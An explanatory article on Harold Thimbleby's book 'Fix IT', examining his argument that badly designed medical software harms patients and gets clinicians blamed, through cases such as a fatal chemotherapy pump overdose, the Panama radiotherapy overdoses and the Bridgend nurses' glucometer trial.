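# Harold Thimbleby's "Fix IT": how poor digital design harms patients

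## What does "Fix IT" claim, and how was it received?

In *Fix IT: See and Solve the Problems of Digital Healthcare* (2021), the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby argues that badly designed software harms patients, and that hospitals then blame the nurses and doctors who were using it. Digital healthcare here means all the computing used in care, including patient records, phone apps, and the programs inside pacemakers, radiotherapy machines and infusion pumps (which deliver a drug into the body at a rate that staff type in). A bug is any fault in a program or its design that makes it do something its users do not expect or want.

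Oxford University Press published the book on 8 October 2021. In January 2024, Thimbleby and his wife Prue published *Patient Safety*, a 30-page booklet based on the book for healthcare staff too busy to read it. The booklet includes advice for people who face blame for an incident involving a computer.

### How Thimbleby came to the subject

Thimbleby is an emeritus professor at Swansea University in Wales. He studied physics, then took a PhD in 1981 in what is now called human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how design helps or hinders them. Much of his early work was on text editors and mobile phones. He told Mori (2023), in *Professor Harold Thimbleby*, an oral history for the Archives of IT, that his route into healthcare began when a car ran over one of his master's students. Visiting the student in intensive care, he saw an infusion pump with a Post-it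 note that read "Don't press this button".

Thimbleby bought one of the pumps with grant money and listed about thirty problems with it. One was a timeout that discarded a partly typed number without warning. If a nurse who wanted a rate of 25 typed the 2, paused for five seconds, and then typed the 5, the pump would deliver at a rate of 5.

He thought there might be a clinical reason for this that a computer scientist wouldn't know, so he talked to anaesthetists and worked for a week in operating theatres, disguised as a porter. He watched six big operations, and some piece of computing went wrong in every one. In one, the ventilator crashed while breathing for a paralysed patient. The anaesthetist sighed, rebooted it, typed the patient's details back in and sat down. When Thimbleby asked whether he would report it, the anaesthetist replied, "Well, the patient's alright."

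Nobody can estimate a failure rate from six operations watched by someone looking for faults. The anaesthetist's answer matters more because it suggests why no good estimate exists.

In 2014 Thimbleby's father died in hospital, and a tearful anaesthetist admitted to Thimbleby that he had made a mistake. Thimbleby told Mori that the official incident report was "all lies", and his complaint got him legalistic letters. He had more success with a two-minute video about his father, in a format that Prue Thimbleby uses with bereaved families. The hospital's chief executive showed it to the board and wrote back with a list of changes. That experience may explain why *Fix IT* relies so heavily on stories.

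### The argument

*Fix IT* has three parts. "Diagnosis" (nine chapters) sets out the risks, "Treatment" (nineteen) looks for solutions, partly in cars and aircraft, and "Prognosis" describes a better future. In an ICT&health interview, *Digital health is exciting, but it also has life-threatening bugs* (2022), Thimbleby described some of the cases: 73 nurses disciplined for what turned out to be a computer problem, a radiographer in prison after fatal overdoses, and a nurse who killed herself after a calculation error.

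The reasoning that connects the cases is a loop, which Thimbleby had been setting out in lectures and papers for years before the book:

1. Digital risks go unseen. Near the start of the book he writes that healthcare is "being held back because we don't see computer's bugs".
2. Unseen errors become harm. If a person or a device notices a slip, someone can put it right. When nothing notices, it may reach the patient, as Thimbleby, Lewis and Williams (2015), in *Making healthcare safer by understanding, designing and buying better IT*, put it.
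3. Staff take the blame. An anaesthetist trains for about 14 years, while the person who programs the anaesthetic machine needs no qualification at all. The book prints the anaesthetist's required topics on one page and leaves the programmer's page blank. When something goes wrong, Thimbleby (2021), in *We need to fix IT*, points out, the users are the only people who have apparently broken any rules.
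4. Nobody corrects the design. Blaming the user removes the need to look at it closely, as Thimbleby (2014), in *Designing IT to make Healthcare Safer*, observed. The next nurse meets the same fault.

Each step is plausible, but the loop would also make evidence for itself scarce. If staff can't recognise software faults and don't report the ones they recover from, incident databases will contain few of them. They would also contain few if such faults rarely hurt anyone. Low counts therefore can't show which explanation is right, so the argument has to rest on experiments with devices and on investigations that look inside them.

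Thimbleby's vocabulary is meant to break the loop at the third step. He prefers "use error" to the common phrase "user error", which blames the user before anyone has established the cause. In *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, the notes to a joint lecture at Gresham College in London, Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) define a use error as an error that occurs while someone is using a computer. The nurse who typed 25 and got 5 made a use error, but someone would have to examine the pump to determine whose fault it was.

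The book also has a chapter on the Swiss cheese model, the psychologist James Reason's picture of how accidents happen. Each layer of defence (a device's own checks, a second nurse, a monitor) is a slice with holes in it. A hazard that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next, but an accident happens when the holes line up. In the ventilator story, the software failed but the anaesthetist stopped the hazard. Thimbleby worried about what would have happened if two things had gone wrong at once.

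*A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* (2026) likewise reports that safety problems in health IT usually arise from interactions between software, workload, human action and organisation, and rarely from one isolated technical fault. If several failures must combine to cause a death, blaming the nurse alone is a bad explanation, and blaming the computer alone isn't much better.

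### Cat thinking and medical AI

Thimbleby says hospitals buy bad software because of "cat thinking", his name for being so charmed by a technology that one stops asking whether it is safe. He told ICT&health that he introduces the idea with his own cat. When it purrs, hormones make him happy, and rigorous thinking no longer matters to him. He says much digital technology is designed to give buyers the same feeling, because being happy leads them to buy.

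His 2014 lecture had an earlier version of this. It borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, effortless thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which Thimbleby called Homer Simpson and Spock. In his account, people buying technology get excited about the latest gadget, as Homer would, and never start the deliberate thinking that Spock represents. Thimbleby compares this with the early use of X-rays. Clarence Dally, an early enthusiast, X-rayed his own hand, suffered radiation damage and later died of cancer. All this explains hospital purchasing only by analogy, since Kahneman's work is about judgement in general and Thimbleby offers no study of the people who choose hospital systems.

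AI is one of Thimbleby's examples of misplaced excitement. He told ICT&health that it can work but "isn't a panacea". He described a company that offered AI to a hospital, took its patient data and then came under a new owner, who got the data without having signed the original agreements. The example illustrates a careless contract, but it isn't evidence of whether the AI was useful.

He was more interesting on the subject a year later, in his conversation with Mori. AI systems that learn from past care pick up its racial and other biases, and Thimbleby counted this partly as progress, since the biases were there already and people can now see them. He worried that people assume the machine is right. He asked whether a doctor should have overruled a machine that misdiagnoses a patient and, if so, what the machine is for. He also expected a company with thousands of lawyers to make sure that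 it isn't the one that gets sued. These remarks date from 2022 and January 2023, so they concern older systems than hospitals can buy now, but the question of who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis applies to newer systems too.

### How much harm?

In the 2014 lecture, Thimbleby put preventable deaths in the UK at 42,000 to 80,000 a year, 20 to 40 times the number killed on the roads. He scaled down an American estimate, published by J. T. James in 2013, by population. This assumes British hospitals are about as dangerous as American ones.

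More importantly, the figure covers all preventable medical error, including late treatment, missed diagnoses and operations on the wrong part of the body. Computers may contribute to any of these, but they can all happen without one, so the figure is not an estimate of deaths from bad software.

Thomas and Thimbleby tried to get to that number in 2018. They started from 440,000 American deaths a year to which preventable events contribute, which scales to 88,000 in the UK. Then they assumed, "conservatively", that computer defects play a part in 1% of them. The result is 880 deaths a year. (They assign these to England, though they had scaled to the population of the whole UK.)

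The 1% is a guess. Four months later, in an article for ITNow (2018), the magazine of the British Computer Society, Thimbleby supposed 10% instead and remarked that this alone would exceed deaths from car accidents. At 10% the toll would be 8,800, well above the 1,713 road deaths that the lecture notes cite for 2013. At 1% it would be 880, about half the road deaths.

Published data don't narrow this down much. Thomas and Thimbleby cite an Australian state database in which 0.2% of incidents were computer-related, and an American database of medication errors in which the share was almost 25%. Using those figures in the same calculation gives anything from 176 to 22,000 deaths. They acknowledged that there had been "virtually no systematic research to study any causal relation". The closest evidence they could cite was a study by Han and colleagues of one children's ward, where mortality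 rose from 2.80% to 6.57% after the hospital introduced a computer system. That rise is alarming, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital.

The starting figure of 88,000 looks too high as well. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues asked experienced doctors to read the case records of 3,400 patients who died in 34 English hospital trusts, 100 from each. The doctors judged that 123 of the deaths, or 3.6%, were more likely than not to have been avoidable. Around 600,000 people die in the UK each year, roughly half of them in hospital, so the same rate would mean about 11,000 avoidable hospital deaths a year.

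James estimated deaths to which an error contributed, which is a looser test. But even if one counts every death where Hogan's reviewers saw any evidence of avoidability, the share is 10%. That comes to about 30,000 deaths, which is still below Thimbleby's range.

Case reviews have their own problems. When two of Hogan's reviewers read the same record, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The share of avoidable deaths fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13, and Hogan and colleagues suspect that part of the fall came from changes in the reviewers, who may have grown more reluctant to criticise colleagues. Reviewers also depend on what staff wrote down, and a software fault that nobody noticed won't be in the notes. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues,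 2017) reports higher estimates from earlier studies, ranging from 6% to 27% of hospital deaths. At 27% the UK total would be about 81,000, so Thimbleby's upper figure isn't absurd, but it depends on the most pessimistic estimate in the literature.

As for the digital share, Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi (2014), in *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, classified 2,010 deaths that staff had reported as safety incidents. Equipment was the problem in 117, about 6%. That category includes equipment that was missing, misused or faulty, and plenty of hospital equipment isn't digital.

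England does not seem to have a national count of harm from health IT for 2025 or 2026, but its safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, is studying cases where electronic record systems used for referrals contributed to harm from missed or delayed care (Mitchell, 2026, *Electronic patient record systems*). Its second interim report, which Patient Safety Learning's *HSSIB Interim report* (2026) lists under 22 October, concerns the risk of losing referrals altogether. The same month, Bone (2026), in *Trust linked to sickle cell death had failed electronic patient record standards*, reported on a hospital trust where a patient had died and whose record system had fallen short of national standards.

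### Reception

The sharpest published criticism predates the book. After newspapers, including The Independent, reported the 2018 lecture as an estimate of hundreds of deaths a year, the NHS's chief information officer replied in NHS England's *What's in a headline?*. He objected that the lecturers had no direct evidence, only American data and an assumed 1%, and he called the result "scaremongering". His criticism of the number was right. He also listed benefits of digital systems, such as a 46% fall in cardiac arrests at the Royal Liverpool hospital after it began using digital tools to spot deteriorating patients. Such benefits are consistent with badly designed systems killing patients, and Thimbleby has never argued for going back to paper.

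The British Medical Association, which represents the UK's doctors, gave "Fix IT" the general medicine prize in its 2022 book awards and made it runner-up for book of the year. The judging panel called it "such an important book", praised its use of examples from outside healthcare, and thought all healthcare staff should read it (BMA, 2022). This is real recognition, as the competition had over 300 entries and more than 170 expert reviewers. But the panels judged books on usefulness to their intended audience, originality and production quality, so a book could win without anyone testing its claims about scale.

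The Royal College of Physicians' Fix IT prize is weaker evidence because Thimbleby himself donated the £5,000, which goes to teams who build or improve digital healthcare, according to the college's *RCP Fix IT in healthcare prize*. Swansea University nonetheless presents the prize as a testament to the book's impact. The college later offered a Harold Thimbleby award for digital transformation, also worth £5,000 and funded by him. The college was evidently happy to support his cause, which is some endorsement, but neither award involved reviewing the book.

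Booksellers print two glowing quotations about the book under the heading "Trade Review". Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, called it "extraordinary", and Martin Elliott, a former medical director of Great Ormond Street children's hospital, wanted it made compulsory for senior people responsible for patient care. Both are well placed to judge, but this is advance praise of the sort publishers collect to sell books. Independent reviews in medical or computing journals are hard to find, and nobody seems to have published a check of the book's cases.

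The best challenge on record came from the ICT&health interviewer, who asked whether mistakes in digital healthcare might be an "acceptable risk" when there is no better alternative. Thimbleby answered that nobody would say this about nuclear power, where software bugs have killed far fewer people. This is a good reply, but it avoids part of the question. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on its benefits and on the drawbacks of the alternative, and the interviewer had pointed out that non-digital care isn't entirely safe either. Thimbleby gave a better answer later in the interview, when he said that much of the risk is unnecessary because regulators don't require developers to be competent and nobody checks what they make.

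The interviewer also wondered whether supporters of digital health would dismiss the book as biased. Thimbleby agreed that most of the stories are disasters, but said that he had documented them carefully and that the success stories told elsewhere have very little evidence behind them. He has a point. When NHS England published its list of successes in 2018, a reader complained underneath that none of the research had links. But weak evidence for the successes doesn't make his disasters a representative sample. A well-documented case can show how a particular design hurt a particular patient, but not how often that happens or how many patients the same technology helped.

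## How can the design of a device or program harm a patient?

Thimbleby's best-documented case is the death of Denise Melanson, a 43-year-old cancer patient in Alberta, Canada. On 31 July 2006 she left an outpatient clinic wearing a portable infusion pump loaded with fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. The bag should have lasted four days but was empty in about four hours, and she died on 22 August. The Alberta Cancer Board asked the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), a non-profit organisation that studies drug errors, to find out why. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) omits all names, but Medical News Today identified Melanson in its coverage of the report.

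### Denise Melanson and the missing division

The doctor's order gave a total dose of 5,250 mg over four days. The pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour, so a nurse had to get from one to the other with three divisions:

1. 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days = 1,312.5 mg per day.
2. 1,312.5 mg per day ÷ 45.57 mg per mL (the concentration of the drug in the bag) = 28.8 mL per day.
3. 28.8 mL per day ÷ 24 hours = 1.2 mL per hour.

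The nurse left out the last division and entered 28.8 as the hourly rate, which was 24 times too fast. The label on the bag made this look right. The pharmacy's computer had printed the volume per 24 hours, 28.8, prominently among more than 20 numbers, with the correct hourly rate after it in brackets. The nurse was new to the unit and had never set up a four-day fluorouracil infusion. For other drugs in the clinic, 28.8 mL per hour was an ordinary rate.

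A second nurse came to check the sum on the way to another job, couldn't find a calculator, worked it out on a scrap of paper and agreed. Neither nurse made a rough estimate, which would have exposed the mistake, because about 130 mL of fluid runs out in four to five hours at nearly 30 mL an hour.

The pump, an Abbott AIM Plus, could have made that estimate for them. Its users had to enter both the volume and the rate, but it never displayed how long the infusion would take. It also had no limits to stop anyone setting a dangerous rate. That evening it beeped, and Melanson found the bag empty. The doctor on call said nothing could be done, because there was no antidote. When Melanson heard the next morning that the nurse wanted to apologise, she sent back a message "not to worry about it".

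ISMP Canada listed 16 causes in order of priority and concluded that none of them alone would have led to her death. The doctor's order came first because it left out the rate, so nurses had to do a complicated calculation. The label came third, the pump's lack of safeguards fifth, and its confusing menus tenth. (To set a rate in mL per hour, the user had to choose an option marked "mL".) Other causes included the weak double check and a treatment protocol that put four days of a dangerous drug into one bag. This supports Thimbleby's view that design matters, but the main causes were the order and the label, not the pump. Both came from computer systems, so they are part of digital healthcare too.

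A computer had already helped catch one mistake in Melanson's treatment. A pharmacist reviewing the order had miscalculated the volume, and a technician noticed because it didn't match the pharmacy system's figure. No similar check compared the nurse's rate with the pharmacy's.

To find out whether the pump and label would confuse other people, the investigators ran a two-hour test at a cancer clinic in Ontario. Six nurses who had never used the AIM Plus took part in five sessions, because one had to leave halfway and another finished for her. Nurses entered wrong data in three of the five sessions, though Thimbleby gives this as three of six nurses. One typed 28.8 in the wrong units and corrected it at once. Another tried to enter 1.2 as milligrams per hour, and the pump rejected it because the minimum was 5, so it did check for very low doses.

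The last of the three entered 28.8 mL per hour, as Melanson's nurse had. An assistant playing the second nurse asked her to confirm the rate, and she did. The assessor then asked whether 28.8 made sense for about 130 mL over four days. She said yes, and was shaken when she learned the true rate.

Thimbleby asks why the manufacturer hadn't run a test like this itself, and points out that an international standard, ISO 62366, requires one. That standard first appeared in 2007, after Melanson's death, but Thimbleby's question is still a good one, because the test reproduced a fatal error in two hours. But five sessions are too few to estimate an error rate, and nurses who used the pump every day would presumably have coped better with its menus, though perhaps not with the label.

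ISMP Canada also searched for similar incidents and found seven other fatal fluorouracil overdoses. In an eighth case, in 2005, a different company's pump ran at 48 mL per hour instead of 2. The rate was again 24 times too high, and it looks like the same slip. The patient survived, having by chance received only a third of the dose of cisplatin, the other drug in the treatment. If nurses in different hospitals make the same mistake on different machines, retraining one of them won't do much. The problem has continued since the AIM Plus case, and ISMP Canada's *Ambulatory Infusion Pumps* (2021) responded to further reports of deaths and severe harm involving portable pumps.

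### The shielding blocks in Panama

Melanson's pump accepted a wrong number entered by a nurse, whereas the software at the Instituto Oncológico Nacional, a cancer hospital in Panama, produced a wrong number itself.

Radiotherapy staff put metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue, and planning software calculates how long the beam should stay on. The hospital's software, made by Multidata, allowed four blocks per beam, but one of the doctors wanted five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. Then, in August 2000, they found they could get round the limit by entering all the blocks as one, tracing one loop around the inner edges and a second around the outer edges.

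The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team to investigate in May 2001. According to the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the software calculated the correct treatment time if the two loops were traced in opposite directions. If they were traced in the same direction, it calculated a dose 10 cm inside the body that was half the true value, and doubled the treatment time to compensate. The team got the same error with a single small block in one corner, so the number of blocks wasn't the cause. Consultants from the MD Anderson Hospital in Texas suspected that the software wasn't counting scattered radiation, but they didn't find a full explanation.

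No warning appeared, and the diagram on the screen looked the same as it did after a correct entry. The manual had no instructions for tracing blocks. According to its separate section on the mathematics, an outline could run clockwise or anticlockwise without affecting the result, which may be true of one loop but was disastrously wrong for two.

People missed the error as well. Two physicists checked each patient's chart, but only for copying mistakes, and nobody recalculated the treatment times by hand. The technologists, whose department treated 70 to 80 people a day, apparently didn't notice that the times were about double those of similar patients. In November 2000 doctors asked the physicists to look into unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients, but the charts seemed fine. Outside auditors tested the software in February 2001 and got accurate results, because nobody had told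 them about the new way of entering blocks. The physicists didn't find the fault until March.

The overdoses affected 28 patients, eight of whom had died by the time the IAEA team arrived. The IAEA judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths and that cancer had caused one. It had too little information about the other two. It expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal. Thimbleby says that 21 patients died from overdoses. Most of those deaths would have occurred after the IAEA's visit, and since all these patients had cancer, radiation did not necessarily cause the later deaths. Five is the better-supported figure, though probably too low as a final toll.

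Olivia Saldaña, who had entered the blocks for some of the patients, went to prison for manslaughter. Thimbleby calls her a radiographer, although in the IAEA's account physicists did this work. He objects that she didn't know about the bug, whereas Multidata had known about it since 1992. He relies on a 2004 article in the magazine *Baseline* for the bug's history, and the IAEA's findings neither confirm nor contradict the 1992 date.

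His summary in the 2014 lecture is too kind to the hospital. It leaves out the workaround and the missing hand calculation. The manual had told users to verify results by independent means. Even so, prison was not a sensible response to a mistake that the software made so easy. The IAEA blamed "a combination of human and technical factors" and took no position on legal responsibility. It recommended that hospitals check treatment times by hand, and that manufacturers make their software as foolproof as possible and display a warning whenever a user departs from the instructions.

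### Lisa Norris and the old form

The Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow upgraded its radiotherapy system, Varis 7, in May 2005. Nobody found a fault in the software's arithmetic, but if a planner selected a certain feature of the new version, a figure in the printed treatment plan already included a multiplication that staff had previously done by hand. Staff went on using the old paper form for their calculations, so they multiplied the figure again. As a result, the setting for each of Lisa Norris's first 19 treatments was too high, and the centre's checks missed the error.

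According to Thimbleby, the official inquiry concentrated on the management, supervision and competence of the person who made "the critical error". It saw no need to talk to the software's suppliers, because "there was no suggestion that these products contributed to the error". Thimbleby objects that, by this reasoning, a computer can be to blame only if it malfunctions. Nobody seems to have evaluated the new design or the effect of the changes, even though an internal memo some months earlier had raised concerns about how the centre controlled the software it bought.

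The inquiry's position has some merit, since the feature was optional, the form belonged to the hospital, and a supplier can't be expected to know what every customer has printed on its paperwork. But the inquiry's reason for leaving the suppliers out was circular, because without asking them it had little chance of learning how clearly the new version marked the change or whether other hospitals had had the same trouble.

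Norris survived the immediate effects of the overdose but died shortly before the inquiry published its report. Thimbleby doesn't claim that the overdose killed her, and the passages he quotes don't include that claim either. Her case is good evidence that a change in software can lead to a serious overdose, but it shouldn't be counted as a death caused by software.

### Keys, cursors and calculators

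Some faults are much simpler, such as counting one key press as two. When someone presses a key, the metal contacts underneath bounce, perhaps 100 times in a millisecond, before they settle, and the program has to ignore the extra contacts. In his 2018 article for the British Computer Society, Thimbleby describes a pump that should have given a patient oxytocin, a drug used to bring on labour, at 36 mL per hour but ran at 366 because the 6 key bounced.

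The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had sent the manufacturer, Cardinal Health, warning letters about key bounce. It later issued a Class 1 recall of 150,000 devices, which meant that it recognised a risk of death. US Marshals seized equipment worth $1.8 million. Here, unlike in Glasgow, the authorities treated the design as the cause. Thimbleby doesn't say what happened to the patient. He points out that the pump's log would show 366 as the nurse's own entry, so an investigator who trusted the log would wrongly blame the nurse.

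The Zimed AD syringe driver, a device that slowly empties a syringe into a patient, has a different flaw. The nurse sets a number with arrow keys. Left and right select a digit, and up and down change it. To enter 0.1, the nurse moves the cursor right to the tenths and presses up. If the nurse presses right once too often, the cursor jumps from the last digit to the first. Pressing up then gives 1000.0, which is 10,000 times too big, and the device accepts it without a warning. In Thomas and Thimbleby's version, the cursor lands on the hundreds and 0.01 becomes 100.0, an error of the same size.

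Thimbleby's team found this by analysing the device, and he doesn't link it to any injury. A nurse might well notice a number that absurd, although Thomas and Thimbleby reply that people in a busy ward have more important things to do than debug software. Smaller errors are harder to spot, and Thimbleby and colleagues found two in common infusion pumps. The B. Braun Infusomat changed an entry of 0.01 mL to 0.1 without warning. The Baxter Colleague 3 ignored the decimal point in 100.5, turning it into 1005.

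Ordinary calculators can also give wrong answers without warning. Thimbleby and colleagues divided the population of Wales, 3,063,500, by that of the world, 6,973,738,433. A Casio gave 0.04 and an iPhone held upright gave 0.004, neither showing an error. The same iPhone turned on its side gave 0.0004, which is correct. The first two answers were probably wrong because the world's population has ten digits and those displays had room for fewer. Dropping the last digit makes the answer ten times too big, and dropping the last two makes it 100 times too big.

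Nobody prescribes drugs in ten-digit numbers, so this example shows the principle better than it shows the danger to patients. Typing the decimal point twice is a more realistic slip. Thimbleby and colleagues suggest this slip might explain the nurse Kimberly Hiatt's tenfold error, but this is speculation, because nobody established how she made the error.

QRISK, an online calculator that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke, provides firmer evidence. In 2016 Thomas and Thimbleby found that it ignored the error if a user typed a number with two decimal points. By 2018 it gave a warning. But if the user pressed "reset", QRISK filled the form with the details of a 64-year-old white non-smoker and reported a risk of 12.3%, which a hurried doctor could mistake for the patient's.

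### Could the machines have caught the errors?

Unseen errors are the second step in Thimbleby's loop, and in most of these cases the machine could have detected them. Without any advanced technology, a pump can reject a rate far outside the normal range for a drug, planning software can refuse an outline made of two loops, and a keypad can ignore a second contact that comes impossibly soon after the first.

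Norris's case fits less well, because no program could have detected that a hospital was still using an old form. The designers could have labelled the figure more clearly or drawn attention to the change, but someone in Glasgow would still have had to revise the paperwork.

A program may also detect an error but fail to stop it. Thomas and Thimbleby describe Mersey Burns, a medical app that warns users if they enter a newborn's weight as 4,880 kg. Someone who believes they typed 4.880 may not understand the warning, and if they enter the number again to check, the warning doesn't reappear. The nurse in Ontario twice defended 28.8, which suggests that just asking users to check a number may achieve little. A fixed limit on the rate would have been safer, if someone had set it correctly for each drug.

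The organisations also had chances to catch the error. Panama's regulator had been asking the hospital for its quality-assurance procedures since 1997, and it began disciplinary action in October 2000, two months after the physicists changed their method. The physicists had never tested the change. One calculation by hand, or one measurement of the beam in a tank of water, would have shown that the treatment time was twice what it should have been.

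## Should clinicians be blamed when a computer may be at fault?

Thimbleby's story of 73 disciplined nurses comes from the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, Wales. Nurses on its stroke ward had to test patients' blood sugar regularly, because a stroke can make diabetes harder to control and its symptoms harder for the patient to notice. In February 2013 the hospital found that readings in some patients' paper notes didn't match its electronic records. The police concluded that nurses had invented the readings, and prosecutors charged five of them with wilful neglect. Neglecting a patient who lacks mental capacity can be a crime even if it does no harm.

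Two of the five, Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh, denied the charges and were cleared in October 2015. The other three had pleaded guilty, and two of them went to prison. Thimbleby, an expert witness for Cahill and Pugh, oversimplified when he told ICT&health that the whole affair turned out to be a computer problem.

The number 73 is also uncertain. Thimbleby (2017), in *Cybersecurity problems in a typical hospital (and probably in all of them)*, cited news reports that over 50 nurses were under investigation. Thimbleby (2018), in *Misunderstanding IT*, put the figure at about 70 and described the same nurses as investigated, suspended and disciplined. The BBC's *Nurse becomes 15th suspended in ABMU records inquiry* counted 15 suspensions at one point, so the larger figures probably include many nurses who were under suspicion but kept working.

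### How a reading could go missing

The nurses used glucometers, handheld meters that measure blood sugar and, in hospitals, send the reading to a database. The company Abbott made both the meters and the database, which was called PrecisionWeb. A reading went through four stages:

1. The nurse scanned the barcode on her staff card and then the patient's barcode, and tested a drop of blood. The meter showed the result, and she wrote it in the paper notes.
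2. The meter stored the result until someone put it in a dock, perhaps after many more tests.
3. The dock sent the results to the hospital's server. Software there put any result in the expected form into PrecisionWeb and the rest into a reject folder.
4. Another system, Conworx, passed the results from PrecisionWeb to the patient's electronic record.

The nurse had what she needed after the first stage. If one of the others failed, she had little reason to notice.

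A reading could reach the database late if its meter sat undocked in a cupboard or on another ward, and Thimbleby found one that had taken four years. The police seized the ward's meters but missed at least two others that had been docked there during the period in question. Each meter could store about 2,000 readings, yet some had done nearly 5,000 tests, so their memories no longer held the nurses' earlier tests.

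The server was underpowered and needed regular rebooting. The hospital's network also kept giving its PCs new addresses, and if someone docked a meter before PrecisionWeb had the new address, the upload failed. Phillip Starling, the prosecution's expert, found a published case in which docking meters at almost the same moment had garbled their data. Abbott had issued a fix, but the hospital hadn't installed it.

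Nurses could also send a reading to the reject folder without knowing it. Patients' barcodes were sometimes hard to scan, so some nurses scanned their own staff card twice instead. The meter accepted this and gave a correct result, but the server rejected the result because it didn't belong to any patient. Thimbleby counted about 700 of these double scans, made with 200 different staff IDs, a quarter of the nurse IDs in the database. The prosecution meant to use them as evidence of bad character. The number of nurses who had double-scanned at least twice was about the same as the number originally under investigation, though Thimbleby acknowledges that this may be a coincidence.

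### Why the judge excluded the evidence

The judge's ruling in *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* is dated 14 October 2015, though the heading misprints the year as 2014. A law journal published it as Crowther (2017). The ruling is more careful than most retellings of the case and less critical of the equipment.

An Abbott scientist had tested the meters and found that they worked and recorded data accurately, and Thimbleby accepted that they were probably reliable. Starling, who worked for the ECRI Institute, a non-profit research organisation, at first thought the missing readings were more likely to be due to double scanning than to a faulty meter. This theory favoured the nurses, since a nurse who scanned her card twice had still done the test. But the test should then have been stored on a meter, and the prosecution said that the missing readings weren't on the meters either. That was probably the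 best evidence against Cahill and Pugh. The defence could answer it only by pointing out that the police had missed some meters and that the others had limited memory.

The database evidence was much weaker. The police had relied on an exported file of 131,087 records, nearly all of them glucose readings. When both experts raised doubts about it, the prosecution produced what it said was the entire system. The two sets of data matched, but neither included the reject folder, which Starling said had been "kept in darkness".

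The prosecution then produced the folder during the hearing. It had been among the case papers from early on, but nobody had seen why it mattered. The judge adjourned, and two days later Starling and Thimbleby delivered a joint report. The folder held 18,546 rejected tests. If these cover the same period as the export, the system had rejected about one test in eight.

None of the rejected tests matched the missing readings, which seemed to help the prosecution. But the file names suggested that someone or something had repeatedly deleted files, and some files were empty, which the format doesn't allow. The daily total of accepted tests dipped in August and on Christmas Day, as one would expect when a hospital has fewer patients, but the total of rejected tests stayed at zero for long periods and then jumped, sometimes to almost double the number accepted. A network fault might explain the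 jumps, since it would reject whole batches at once, but it wouldn't explain the signs of deletion in the file names. The experts agreed that the folder had lost a significant amount of data.

The prosecution then called Nick Reece, a support specialist at Abbott. He had visited the hospital in 2013 to fix problems with the system, and had moved rejected results back into the main database before preparing the export. He kept no notes, because he didn't know about any investigation and considered the work routine. He remembered searching for particular staff IDs, but not which ones or whether he had found them.

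So nobody could tell whether the files missing from the folder had gone into the database or disappeared. Crowther compared PrecisionWeb to a tank and the reject folder to an open pool, which might lose water by "evaporation and seepage". Unless the court knew the full contents of both, a missing reading didn't prove that the nurse had skipped the test. He excluded the database searches under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which allows a judge to keep out evidence that would make a trial unfair. He called the prosecution's suggestion that the jury decide between the experts "unrealistic and faintly desperate", given how much the experts agreed.

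The judge allowed the prosecution to continue with the meters alone if it thought they held a complete record. The prosecution offered no evidence, and the judge directed the jury to find both women not guilty, according to *Computers make mistakes lose data and mangle things*, a short account that Thimbleby wrote for the Royal College of Physicians.

The court therefore decided that the prosecution couldn't prove the data were complete, not that Cahill's and Pugh's readings had once existed and Abbott had deleted them. Thimbleby goes further, writing that "Abbott's engineer had deleted this data". He also quotes the ruling's statement that he "has shown that the chain has various breaks where the data can be lost", but the judge was summarising the defence barrister's argument there. The judge accepted the core of that argument, but his own conclusion was narrower.

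He also criticised the hospital for not switching on PrecisionWeb features that would have tied every test to a patient's ID. He found this "striking", because the features would have reduced rejected tests and made the records much easier to check.

### The nurses who pleaded guilty

The same judge sentenced the other three nurses for what he called "clear-eyed and calculated deception". According to BBC's *Nurses jailed over faked results*, Rebecca Jones had made 51 false entries and received eight months in prison, Lauro Bertulano had made 26 and received four months, and Natalie Jones had made four and received a community order. One patient, who should have had a test every two hours, went 26 hours without one. The Nursing and Midwifery Council later struck all three nurses off its register, as RCNi's *Three nurses struck off for faking patient blood sugar readings* reported.

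Thimbleby has argued that nurses sometimes accept blame because computer evidence seems impossible to dispute. In his BCS article he asked, "Who can argue with gigabytes?" His warning is fair for guilty pleas in general, and these three nurses pleaded guilty before anyone had understood the reject folder. But they kept to their pleas after the other case collapsed. Their lawyers told the court about stress, night shifts with only two staff, and cutting corners in the hope of catching up later. The BBC's account includes no claim that the nurses had done the tests.

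Thimbleby also writes that there was no patient harm "or any poor care". The health board's own review found no lasting harm, but HuffPost's *Bridgend Nurses Jailed After Making Up Blood Sugar Readings For Patients* adds that some patients had short-term symptoms or discomfort before staff stabilised their blood sugar. The family of the woman who waited 26 hours had complained repeatedly and said staff ignored them. It was also plausible to suspect nurses of falsifying records. In BBC's *Bronglais Hospital diabetic patient's records 'falsified,' watchdog finds*, the Welsh ombudsman described false monitoring records for a patient at another hospital and thought poor ward management was to blame.

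### The disciplinary hearing

After the trial, the health board resumed the disciplinary proceedings it had suspended during the criminal case. Thimbleby obtained the records of one nurse's hearing. The panel used the same database to conclude that she hadn't done nine blood tests, on the grounds that disciplinary cases need less proof than criminal ones. Thimbleby sent in the judge's ruling and an explanation, but they had no effect. The hospital replied that he had analysed the police's evidence and not the hospital's own data. He pointed out that the hospital could have compared the two at any time.

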